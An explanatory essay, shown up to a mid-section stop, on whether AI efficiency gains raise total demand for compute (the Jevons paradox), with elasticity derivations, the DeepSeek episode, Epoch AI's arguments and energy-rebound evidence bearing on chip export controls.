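# Jevons effects in AI: whether efficiency gains raise total demand for compute, and what follows for hardware controls

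## What the Jevons argument claims and when it holds

Compute is the work done by the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers measure it in operations, hours of chip time or electrical power. Compute is expensive, and AI developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less of it. According to the Jevons argument, named after the nineteenth-century English economist William Stanley Jevons, these savings raise total demand for compute, even though each unit of work needs less of it.

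According to the Jevons argument, a technical advance that lets developers do a given piece of AI work with less compute makes the work cheaper. Customers then buy so much more of it that total demand for compute rises, and chips that are hard to make keep their strategic value or gain more. The argument has a following in technology policy because the United States has, since 2022, limited which AI chips companies may sell to China. Those limits would lose their force if better software made advanced chips unimportant, but rising demand would preserve or increase the leverage of whoever controls the supply. The argument depends mostly on customers increasing their use enough to outweigh the compute saved on each unit of work, which the engineering doesn't guarantee.

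### Coal in 1865

Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when people in Britain worried that the country would run short of coal. A common reassurance was that better engines and furnaces would make the supply last longer. Jevons agreed that engines could improve a lot, since by his account a good one got at most about a sixth of the work from coal that the theory of heat allowed. But he wrote that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use with lower consumption. "The very contrary is the truth", he argued, because using coal more economically would increase the amount consumed.

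Jevons explained the mechanism using the iron trade. If blast furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and demand for it grows. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. Jevons reported that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and that their total coal consumption then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

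The steam engine was a starker example. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anybody could afford to run it, so, as Jevons put it, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers increased the engine's efficiency ten- or fifteen-fold in less than a century, and each improvement made it worth using for new purposes, such as draining mines, supplying towns with water and driving factory machinery.

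Jevons limited his claim to industry, a restriction that people who cite him often omit. He set aside the coal that households burned for warmth, about a third of the national total. He thought families could burn less and that most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations. In industry, a cheaper input makes new lines of business profitable. Jevons also relied on effects beyond the trade that became more efficient, since cheap iron stimulated other industries that burned coal. The Scottish figures show only the order of events. Railways and a growing population were also raising demand for iron in those decades, and Jevons had no way to separate their contribution from that of the better furnace.

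*Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, a 2025 Digitopoly column for the magazine IEEE Micro, applies the argument to AI. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, replace coal as the input, and runs of an algorithm replace turns of a wheel as the output. A January 2025 post by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, prompted the column by invoking Jevons. The column is more cautious than the post. It concludes that total use of the input could plausibly rise or fall, and that the argument alone does not settle which.

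### Rebound and elasticity

Energy economists have studied the same problem for decades. They define the rebound effect as the share of the expected energy saving that extra use cancels. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model would save 10 kilowatt-hours if the owner used it the same amount. But because cooling is now cheaper, the owner runs it a little more, which adds back 1 kilowatt-hour, a rebound of 10 percent. If the extra use had added back 12 kilowatt-hours, the rebound would have been 120 percent and the household would have used 102 kilowatt-hours, more than before. A rebound above 100 percent is a Jevons effect, which the energy literature often calls backfire.

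The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent, all else equal. If the elasticity of demand for cooling is 0.5, an efficiency gain that makes cooling one percent cheaper leads the owner to buy half a percent more of it, and half of the expected saving disappears. For small changes, the rebound equals the elasticity. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, derive this rule formally and illustrate it with driving. If the elasticity of distance driven with respect to fuel cost per kilometre is 0.1, a 10 percent gain in fuel efficiency cuts petrol use by 9 percent. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is below 1 and elastic when it is above 1, and only elastic demand produces a Jevons effect.

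In energy, where the idea began, Gillingham and colleagues conclude that existing research gives little support to the backfire hypothesis, though they add that economists still poorly understand the effects on the economy as a whole. The Jevons argument for AI therefore cannot rest on evidence from coal or air conditioners. It needs evidence that buyers of AI respond much more to price than buyers of cooling or petrol do. Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for rented cloud computing, the nearest comparable product, fall on both sides of 1.

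### Deriving the condition

A short derivation makes the requirement exact. AI companies usually charge for the use of a language model by the token, a unit of text that the model reads or writes. Let A stand for compute efficiency, the number of tokens of a given quality that one unit of compute yields, and let c be the price of a unit of compute. If compute is the only cost, and sellers charge what it costs them, the price of a token is

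p = c / A

Suppose that token demand follows a curve with constant elasticity e, where k stands for everything other than price that affects how many tokens people want:

T = k · p^(−e)

The compute needed to produce those tokens is T divided by A. Substituting c/A for p gives

C = k · c^(−e) · A^(e−1)

In this expression, higher efficiency lowers the compute used per token, which contributes the −1 in the exponent. It also lowers the price per token, which raises the number of tokens used and contributes the e. At a fixed compute price, total compute demand rises with efficiency only if e is greater than 1.

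If efficiency rises tenfold and the price of compute stays the same, tokens cost a tenth of what they did. With an elasticity of 1.5, token use rises by a factor of about 32 and compute demand by a factor of about 3.2. With an elasticity of 0.7, token use still rises fivefold, but compute demand falls by half. An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves compute demand unchanged. The rule that rebound equals elasticity does not hold for changes this large. A tenfold gain would save 90 percent of the compute if token use stayed the same. At an elasticity of 0.7 it saves 50 percent, so the rebound is about 45 percent rather than 70.

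Hull and Sattath (2026) find the same threshold in computing in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*. They study a proposal to replace the throwaway calculations of cryptocurrency mining with useful ones, such as the matrix multiplications used in AI models. The mining reward then subsidizes useful computing. They show that when the reward is small relative to the market, total electricity use rises if demand for useful computing is elastic and falls if it is inelastic. In one example, the demand curve is Q = 1 + 3(1 − P), which has an elasticity of 3 at the starting price of 1. The subsidy lowers the price by a sixth, users buy 50 percent more computing, and total electricity use rises by 20 percent even though the old mining has stopped.

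Their demand curve is a straight line, so elasticity falls as the price falls. This matters for AI because its efficiency gains are large. For users with this demand curve and a fixed compute price, a 50 percent efficiency gain raises compute demand by a third, a threefold gain leaves it unchanged, and a tenfold gain cuts it by 63 percent, even though demand was very elastic at the outset. The derivation treats e as constant for convenience, but a high elasticity measured after a modest price cut may not hold after a much larger one. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell make a related point about heating, where rebound should fall quickly once a room is warmer than about 22 degrees because nobody wants it hotter. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about how close AI users are to a similar saturation point.

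*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes algorithmic efficiency, the performance a model reaches for a given number of operations (A in the derivation), from hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. It uses "compute efficiency" for the two combined. When hardware improves, the price of an operation, c, falls. Because compute demand contains the factor c^(−e), demand for operations then rises at any elasticity e above zero. If the price halves and e is 0.7, demand for operations still rises by about 60 percent. Growth in the world's total AI operations is therefore not evidence of a Jevons effect when chips are also getting better.

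A chip that does twice the work at the same price halves the cost of an operation, which multiplies demand for operations by 2^e and demand for chips by 2^(e−1). When one counts chips, then, the threshold is again 1, and demand rises only if e exceeds it. This count is often the relevant one for anyone interested in controlling chips.

### When the supply of chips cannot grow

So far the price of compute has stayed put, as if the chip industry could deliver any quantity at the going rate. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell state the equivalent assumption for energy openly, that its price does not depend on how efficiently people use it. Ghoddusi and Roy (2017), in *Supply elasticity matters for the rebound effect*, drop that assumption in a model of transport fuel and find that the rebound depends on the elasticity of supply as well as that of demand. For AI the extension is short. Let the quantity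 of compute on offer be

C = s · c^h

where h is the percentage rise in supply when the price of compute rises by one percent, and s sets the scale. Setting supply equal to demand and solving, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to", gives

c ∝ A^((e−1)/(e+h)) and C ∝ A^(h(e−1)/(e+h))

Both exponents have the same sign as e − 1, so the threshold is still e = 1. The value of h determines how much of the effect is a larger quantity of compute and how much is a higher price for it. If supply is completely fixed, h and the exponent on quantity are both zero, so compute use cannot rise. The whole effect is then on the price of compute, which is multiplied by A^((e−1)/e), or about 2.2 for a tenfold efficiency gain and e = 1.5.

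The table gives the outcome of a tenfold efficiency gain for two elasticities and three supply conditions. Each entry is the new level as a multiple of the old one.

| Elasticity of demand | Supply of compute | Token price | Tokens used | Token spending | Compute used | Price of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Unlimited at a fixed price | 0.10 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | Partly responsive (h = 1) | 0.16 | 16 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
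| 1.5 | Fixed (h = 0) | 0.22 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Unlimited at a fixed price | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | Partly responsive (h = 1) | 0.067 | 6.7 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | Fixed (h = 0) | 0.037 | 10 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

If the supply of chips is fixed and demand is elastic, the efficiency gain more than doubles the value of existing chips, which is the clearest case of the last step in the Jevons argument. If demand is inelastic, the same chips lose almost two-thirds of their value. In practice, owners would switch some of them off if the price of compute fell below the cost of electricity, so compute use would also fall somewhat. A high market price reflects what buyers would pay, but whether it also gives a government leverage over them is a separate question.

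In the months after an efficiency gain in AI, the stock of advanced chips is close to fixed, so higher demand mainly raises rental prices and lengthens waiting lists. Over several years, manufacturers can expand production, and more of the increase in demand leads to additional chips. They expand slowly because production depends on a few hardware chokepoints, stages of the supply chain controlled by so few firms that a government can restrict who gets chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce almost all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it in use. A government with authority over even one of these stages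 can affect the rest of the chain.

An efficiency gain also changes what actors can do with the chips they already have. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given capability, and the performance effect is that those with the most compute can build more capable systems than before. Tucker and colleagues (2020) introduced both effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, which dealt with gains in the use of training data, and Pilz and colleagues applied them to compute. As an example of falling costs, Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Both effects can occur at any value of e, whether or not total demand for compute rises.

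### What the derivation assumes

The formula p = c/A holds only if sellers pass their savings on to buyers. If efficiency gains halve a company's computing costs but it keeps its prices the same, customers have no reason to buy more. The company's need for compute then halves too, unless it spends the savings on something else that uses chips, such as training a larger model. If prices fall by half a percent for every one percent gain in efficiency, the elasticity e has to exceed 2, rather than 1, for total compute use to rise.

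The same arithmetic applies when compute is only part of the cost of supplying tokens. If compute makes up half the price of a token and salaries, software and profit make up the rest, a small efficiency gain lowers the price by only half as much, so demand must again be twice as responsive for total compute use to rise. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell argue that, for energy, capital costs reduce the rebound in many instances and that the calculation should also include people's own time. Time matters in AI too. For example, a law firm that pays a lawyer to check each machine-drafted contract may find that even free tokens would hardly lower the cost of a finished contract, and would then have little reason to use more tokens.

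A is meaningful only if quality stays constant. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a "zero-cost breakthrough", in which a product becomes more efficient but is otherwise the same, from changes that combine efficiency with a different price or different features. Only the response to a zero-cost breakthrough measures a pure rebound. New AI models are rarely zero-cost breakthroughs because they tend to be both more efficient and more capable, so a customer who doubles their use after an upgrade may be responding to the better answers.

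Other influences on demand, represented by k, can also change. People learn what the tools are good for, software companies build them into products, and employers change their rules. Suppose that efficiency rises tenfold, the elasticity is only 0.7, and k grows fivefold over the same period for reasons unconnected with price. Compute demand then rises by a factor of 2.5. Efficiency and compute rise together, as the Jevons argument predicts, but the efficiency gain has halved demand relative to what it would otherwise have been. The Jevons argument is a claim about what demand would have been without the efficiency gain. A chart of rising compute use doesn't show that, and Jevons's evidence from Scottish furnaces has the same weakness.

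In the Jevons argument, e is the elasticity of the whole market, which is usually lower than a single company's own-price elasticity, the response of one product's sales to its own price. When one company cuts its price, some of its new sales come from rivals, and its own-price elasticity includes them. An efficient technique that spreads through the industry lowers all prices together, so no company gains sales by undercutting the others.

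### Tokens, token spending and compute

Both sides of the debate cite figures for AI use, but these measure different things. Token counts measure text. Token spending is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. Compute is the work the chips do. In the derivation, when the price of a token equals its computing cost, token spending equals compute multiplied by the price of compute. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) contains the matching result for spending, that buyers spend more in total as the price falls if demand is strictly elastic. It adds that demand for AI inference, the running of trained models, should be strictly elastic because lower prices make previously uneconomical applications viable, but this is an expectation rather than an estimate.

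Token counts are the weakest guide of the three. In both fixed-supply rows of the table, token use rises exactly tenfold, whether demand is elastic or inelastic, because the same chips each produce ten times as many tokens. Token spending and the price of compute both rise when demand is elastic and fall when it is inelastic. A tenfold rise in the world's token use is therefore compatible with chips becoming either scarcer or nearly worthless.

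Token counts also become a worse measure of compute when customers change what they buy. If a customer moves the same requests from a small model to one that needs five times the compute per token, the token count stays flat and compute rises fivefold. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a halving of the price of access to a model. The simulated users buy more tokens, with an elasticity above 1, and shift towards heavier and more complex workflows. The elasticity follows from the simulation's equations, so it isn't evidence of how real customers behave, but the shift towards heavier work is a plausible reason for token counts to understate compute. Token sales also exclude the large amounts of compute that developers use to train models and run experiments.

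Token spending can also be a misleading measure of compute use, because sellers sometimes set prices below cost or give the product away. Free users take up compute but add nothing to spending. Suppose two companies each halve their token price, and their customers' price elasticity of demand is 0.5. One now produces each token with half the compute, while the other has made no efficiency gain and is selling at a loss to win business. Both see token use rise by about 41 percent and token spending fall by about 29 percent, but the efficient company uses about 29 percent less compute than before and the other uses about 41 percent more.

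## The case that cheaper AI raises demand for chips

The Jevons argument became famous in discussions of AI in the last week of January 2025, after DeepSeek, an AI company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released two models. V3, a general-purpose language model, came out in December 2024. R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, followed on 20 January. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was then selling. Anybody could download R1, and DeepSeek appeared to have built both models for very little money.

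### What the $5.6 million paid for

The $5.576 million figure that alarmed investors comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The run used the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The chip-hours, which measure compute, are believable because standard formulas predict about 2.5 million for a model of V3's size, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025).

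The dollar figure covers only part of the cost of creating V3. DeepSeek noted that it excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which engineers compare designs. For example, to choose a single setting for one stage of Olmo 3, an openly published language model, the developers tried four candidates on 256 chips each for 36 hours (*Olmo 3*, 2025). That comes to about 37,000 chip-hours, a quarter of the 147,000 that DeepSeek reported for all of R1's training. R1's reported cost of $294,000 also leaves out the cost of V3, the model DeepSeek built it on.

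Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, estimated DeepSeek's hardware at about $1 billion, BGR reported, based on unconfirmed reports that it had 50,000 advanced chips. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not vastly different from that of American laboratories.

The efficiency gain was still real. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that V3 used about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models while matching or beating Llama 3 405B, a leading open model from Meta. Epoch AI also reports that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold each year, so a tenfold saving is about two years of ordinary improvement. Amodei also thought V3 was on trend, reckoning that costs fall about fourfold a year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models. On those numbers,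 according to Data Center Dynamics, a training cost an eighth of that of year-old American models would have been unremarkable.

### The sell-off and the reply

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86 percent. The company lost $589 billion in market value (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025), though other outlets put the loss a few billion higher. No company had ever lost so much in a day. Investors also sold Broadcom, TSMC and ASML, which are among the firms that the supply of advanced chips depends on (Fortune, 2025). Many of the sellers reasoned that if a good model needs a tenth of the chips, the world will buy fewer chips. In terms of the earlier derivation, they assumed an elasticity below 1.

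Before the market opened, Satya Nadella had replied "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on LinkedIn and X, with a link to the Wikipedia article. He predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible "we will see its use skyrocket". GeekWire pointed out that the theory would presumably benefit Microsoft, which had by then invested tens of billions of dollars in data centres and other AI infrastructure. Nadella's prediction was also narrower than many readers took it to be. More use of AI means more tokens, but token use can grow while demand for compute shrinks.

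In Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate*, Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, called DeepSeek's achievement a positive supply shock that would "massively increase demand for AI compute". Analysts at Morgan Stanley also saw signs of a Jevons effect. Roubini's own note, *The DeepSeek Surprise/Shock* (2025), is mostly about share prices and growth. He expected the shock to raise the economy's potential output and, over time, to lift stock markets. That could happen even if Nvidia sold fewer chips, since cheap AI helps the companies that buy it.

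Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, gave good reasons to expect buyers to respond strongly to cheaper AI. In *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, Kahn (2025) wrote that high running costs had kept large organisations from finding uses of AI that paid for themselves, and that cheaper models would let them put AI into many more processes. He added that reasoning models give better answers when they use more compute to answer a question. For example, R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek's R1, solved 77.9 percent of competition problems on a single attempt and 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts, which takes about 16 times the compute. Kahn did not estimate how strongly buyers would respond, and users may not think nine extra points worth the price.

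### Why an efficiency gain can lead to a bigger training run

Epoch AI published a more careful version of the argument in an early 2025 essay on algorithmic progress, its term for improvements that let developers get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI rejects the analogy with coal because studies rarely find a Jevons effect in modern energy markets and the size of the rebound varies between markets. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, for example, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved fuel. Epoch AI therefore looks for evidence in AI itself. Its claim is about spending on compute, both in real terms and as a share of gross domestic product (GDP).

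Part of the case is the performance effect. AI models improve predictably with training compute, so a developer who learns to use chips twice as efficiently can train a better model than planned with the same chips. In an example from Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a model that solves 40 percent of a set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train, and one that solves 60 percent costs $100 million. An innovation that doubles efficiency halves both costs. On those numbers, a developer who keeps the $100 million budget would reach about 66 percent.

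Whether the developer keeps, raises or cuts the budget depends on what the better model is worth. Let V be the value of a model to its developer. V depends on effective compute E, which is compute C multiplied by compute efficiency A. Raising effective compute by 1 percent costs 1 percent of the budget, so a profit-seeking developer keeps adding chips until 1 percent more effective compute is worth just 1 percent of the budget. With c as the price of compute, this gives

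c · C = dV / d(ln E)

An efficiency gain gives a developer more effective compute for the same money. If each doubling of effective compute is worth as much as the last, the gain doesn't change the developer's best budget. A developer for whom every doubling is worth $100 million should spend about $144 million, however efficient the algorithms become. If later doublings are worth more than earlier ones, the budget rises. If each doubling makes the model 15 percent more valuable, a tenfold efficiency gain raises the physical compute in the most profitable training run by about 80 percent. If later doublings are worth less, because the model is already good enough for what customers want, the budget falls.

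Amodei's statements support both of the first two cases. He wrote that efficiency gains typically cause companies to spend "more, not less" on training, which requires later doublings to be worth more. But he also wrote that companies pour the savings into smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend". In that case the rebound in training is exactly 100 percent, and the efficiency gain neither raises nor lowers chip demand from training.

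### New architectures and distilled copies

The performance effect also depends on the kind of innovation. Epoch AI attributes V3's efficiency mainly to changes in the model's architecture that should keep working at larger scales than anyone has tried. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, choosing the groups of parameters, or "experts", that suit the token. Such models waste compute if a few experts get most of the tokens. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead raised or lowered each expert's chance of selection. Another change, multi-head latent attention, compresses the intermediate results that a model must keep in memory for the text it has already read.

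A developer with 100,000 chips can use both techniques as readily as one with 2,000, and can train a better frontier model with them. DeepSeek also reported that its training software hides most of the delay in passing data between chips, which should let it build larger models without extra overhead. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so the benefit at much larger scales was still an expectation when Epoch AI wrote, though a well-founded one.

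In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, most of them R1-style worked solutions, to train existing open models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. The samples averaged about 5,400 tokens and totaled about 4.3 billion, compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens of text on which DeepSeek trained V3. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the distilled models outperformed small models that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind R1. DeepSeek wrote that it released the distilled models to give more people access to powerful AI with less energy use.

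Distillation therefore produces mostly an access effect. Copying a strong model teaches its owner nothing that would make the next training run more worthwhile. It may even make that run less worthwhile by lowering V, because a developer earns less from a new model if rivals can cheaply imitate it within months. Cheap copies can still raise total demand for compute, but only if users' demand has a price elasticity above 1. An architectural improvement also lowers the price for users, but it raises demand more because it gives the largest developers a reason to keep or enlarge their training budgets.

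### AI as a substitute for labour

Epoch AI's argument about the use of trained models rests on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that a company can get some of its work done either by staff or by AI. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage by which the company increases its use of AI relative to labour when AI becomes one percent cheaper relative to wages. If σ is constant, then

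(spending on AI) / (spending on labour) ∝ (price of AI / wage)^(1−σ)

When AI gets cheaper, its share of the company's spending rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. Economists call AI and labour gross substitutes in the first case and gross complements in the second.

Suppose a company spends $100 on answering customers' questions, $1 of it on AI and $99 on staff, and the price of AI falls tenfold. If the total budget stays at $100 and the elasticity of substitution between AI and staff (σ) is 2, spending on AI rises to about $9.20. If σ is 0.5, it falls to about 32 cents. When tokens cost only the compute they use, and the price of compute stays the same, the company's use of compute changes in proportion to its AI spending, so it rises ninefold in the first case and falls by two-thirds in the second.

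With a fixed total budget, σ and the price elasticity of demand for AI are linked by

e = σ(1 − s) + s

where s is AI's share of the budget. The price elasticity exceeds 1 exactly when σ does, so Epoch AI's condition and the one in the earlier derivation agree. While AI's share is small, e is nearly equal to σ. As AI takes over the budget, e falls towards 1, and further efficiency gains stop raising demand for compute. How far the Jevons effect can run therefore depends on the size of the budget that AI could take over.

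Workers in the United States receive about 60 percent of GDP, while spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6 percent. Epoch AI argues that if AI could do every job people do, companies would have reason to spend at least as much on compute as they now spend on wages, which would raise compute's share of the economy a hundredfold. Spending in dollars could grow even more, because Epoch AI expects such AI to make the economy much larger.

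The hundredfold figure is best treated as an upper bound on what replacing labour can add to compute's share of GDP, and the actual rise could be much smaller. A company would pay up to $50,000 a year for a system that replaces a $50,000-a-year employee. But if the system needs only $5,000 of compute a year and its sellers compete on price, the company would pay about $5,000. If AI replaced all labour on those terms, spending on compute would rise tenfold. The rise would approach a hundredfold only if companies bought ten times as much work, or if chips were so scarce that their owners could charge nearly the full wage.

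Partial automation also limits growth in demand for compute. In the earlier law firm example, σ is very high within drafting, but drafting and checking are complements because a finished contract needs both. Demand for compute would keep growing only if AI learned to do the checking too.

Epoch AI similarly expects spending on compute to rise only if AI keeps opening new uses, and it cites the history of computers as a warning. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. For decades spending on computers grew faster than the economy, rising from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. It then shrank relative to the economy, although computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that markets had become saturated, much as a person who owns a smartphone gains little from a second one. By Epoch AI's account, if everyone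 already had a good enough chatbot, halving the compute needed to run it would mainly reduce total computation. Its forecast of rising demand therefore depends on AI automating many kinds of work that chatbots could not do in early 2025.

### What the spending record can prove

Epoch AI cites past trends as evidence that AI has so far behaved like a gross substitute. During the era of deep learning, the approach behind today's AI models, the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, yet spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. Epoch AI concludes that this record contradicts the idea that algorithmic progress reduces spending. The record does show that spending can rise while algorithms improve, but it doesn't establish the Jevons claim that spending would have been lower without the improvements.

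As an illustration, if both trends ran for ten years, the threefold annual efficiency gain would compound to a factor of about 59,000, and spending would rise a thousandfold. If only efficiency moved demand, this would imply an elasticity of about 1.6, well above the threshold of 1. But if demand also grew a thousandfold for reasons unconnected with efficiency, the factor k in the earlier derivation, the elasticity would be exactly 1, and efficiency gains would have contributed nothing to the growth in spending. With an elasticity of 0.7, k would have to have grown about 27,000-fold. That is a large increase, but the market started from almost nothing. Epoch AI notes that before about 2020 no AI system could hold a long, coherent conversation, so the main product that companies now sell did not exist for the first half of the period. Investors' enthusiasm and the discovery that larger models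 reliably perform better also drew in money.

A supporter of the argument can fairly answer that efficiency gains caused some of this growth. Better algorithms helped make conversation with AI possible, and a new product that exists because of them is an example of the performance effect. But more chips helped too, and the two trends don't show how much each contributed.

Causation may also run the other way, from spending to efficiency. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, for example, excludes its trial runs. Companies that buy more chips can test more ideas, so rising spending would speed up algorithmic progress even if efficiency had no effect on demand. To separate these explanations, researchers would need cases in which AI became cheaper for only some buyers, for reasons unrelated to how much they wanted it.

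## The case that efficiency saves compute

Energy economists can study how efficiency affects consumption using comparisons that AI researchers lack. Petrol prices change for reasons unrelated to any one driver's wishes, and researchers have given households new appliances and recorded how they used them. In most of this work efficiency saves energy, because people offset only part of the saving by using more. Sceptics of the Jevons argument rely on this evidence and on the history of computers, whose share of American spending stopped growing around 2000 although computation kept getting cheaper.

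### How much of the saving people take back

For rich countries, Gillingham and colleagues selected studies that used experiments, natural experiments or repeated observations of the same places or households. Most of these studies measure how people respond to the price of fuel or electricity, and the reviewers treat that price elasticity as a measure of the rebound.

Rebounds for driving and household electricity generally fall between 5 and 40 percent, and most are below 25. The rebound for American driving was 4.5 percent between 1997 and 2001. A German study of driving from 1997 to 2009 found 46 percent, perhaps because Germans have better public transport as an alternative. Studies of household electricity in Illinois, California and Connecticut found between 9 and 12 percent.

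Demand can also become less responsive to price over time. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent rise in the price of petrol cut American consumption by 2 to 3 percent in the short run. From 2001 to 2006, the same rise cut it by less than 1 percent. Higher incomes probably explain part of the change, since a household that already makes every trip it wants would drive little more if driving became cheaper.

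Estimates of the demand response in low- and middle-income countries mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.4, much like those for rich countries, although a supporter of the Jevons argument might expect a bigger response where many people still go without. Gillingham and colleagues warn that the data from low- and middle-income countries are poor, so these estimates are weak evidence that unmet demand makes little difference.

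In one field trial, the economist Lucas Davis gave households more efficient washing machines. Their washing rose by only 0.06 percent for each 1 percent fall in its cost, even though the new machines were also larger and gentler on clothes. In a Mexican programme that paid people to replace old appliances, new refrigerators cut electricity use by only 7 percent, and new air conditioners raised it. The increase may not be a Jevons effect, because the new appliances may have been larger or quieter, and the subsidy also left families with more money. With new AI models, it is similarly hard to separate the effect of efficiency from that of other improvements.

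People also spend what they save on other things that use energy. Adding this gives a total of 20 to 40 percent in most cases. A further rebound comes through the energy market itself. If efficient cars reduce the demand for oil, its price falls and other people burn more. For small changes, the share of the saving lost in this way is roughly

e / (e + h)

where e is the elasticity of demand for oil and h the elasticity of supply. With e at 0.4 and h at 1, the loss is about 29 percent. It approaches 100 percent as h approaches zero but cannot exceed it, so this channel alone never produces a Jevons effect.

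The same reasoning applies to chips, whose supply is nearly fixed in the short run. A sceptic should therefore expect an efficiency gain to lower the rental price of compute first and reduce orders for new chips later. Busy data centres in the months after an efficiency gain are weak evidence for either side.

Gillingham and colleagues also account for the rebound from faster economic growth. They cite simulations that put this part of the rebound at 11 percent for Britain and, for the world economy, at 21 percent in 2020 and 41 percent in 2030. They judge, in what they call a subjective estimate, that the total rebound will not exceed 60 percent in most cases. If the total for AI were 60 percent, an innovation that would save 10 percent of the world's compute if use stayed the same would still save 4 percent.

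### The Khazzoom–Brookes position

In the 1980s the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes separately challenged the view that efficiency saves energy. In their view, studies of drivers and washing machines miss the effect on the whole economy. Companies that use energy more productively expand, which raises total energy use. In 1992 Harry Saunders named the idea the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate and tested it in the standard theory of economic growth. He found that efficiency gains raise total energy use under a wide range of assumptions. Hull and Sattath treat his paper as the canonical theoretical statement of the position.

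The Cobb–Douglas production function, a common choice in growth theory, shows how this happens. Let output be

Y = X^(1−s) · (A · E)^s

where X is labour and capital together, E is energy, A is energy efficiency and s is energy's share of costs. Companies buy energy until the last unit only just pays for itself. If X and the price of energy stay fixed, this gives

E ∝ A^(s/(1−s))

The exponent is positive, so energy use must rise with efficiency. If energy is 5 percent of costs, doubling efficiency raises energy use by about 4 percent, a rebound of about 107 percent. The function has a built-in elasticity of demand of 1/(1−s), where s is energy's share of costs. This is always above 1, so anyone who chooses the function has assumed the Jevons effect.

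Gillingham and colleagues make this objection to Saunders's model and to many that followed. If energy and other inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the rebound is zero. They think energy is closer to that case, because people want energy only to run something else. They cite a simulation model of pollution-abatement policies that sets the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs at 0.8. With that value and the same 5 percent cost share, doubling efficiency would cut energy use by roughly 10 percent.

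Simulations of whole economies often give rebounds above 100 percent, but those of the British economy range from negative rebounds to very large Jevons effects, depending on how the modellers set them up. Two studies of historical data, by Tsao and colleagues (2010) and by Saunders (2013), found that efficiency raised energy use. Gillingham and colleagues object that energy use and efficiency both grew alongside incomes for a century, and that nobody can observe how much energy would have been used without the efficiency gains.

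That objection weakens the evidence for the postulate but does not show that the postulate is false. The sceptics' measurements are good for drivers and households over a few years but poor for new industries over decades, the case Jevons wrote about and AI companies are betting on.

### Computers after 2000

Computers are a closer precedent than cars. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus for a fall of more than a trillionfold in the cost of computation since 1945, but that figure is loose. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, reports a seven-trillionfold fall in the inflation-adjusted price, starting from pencil-and-paper arithmetic in 1850. His table implies a fall of about 190 billionfold between the median machine of the 1940s and the median machine of 2000 to 2006.

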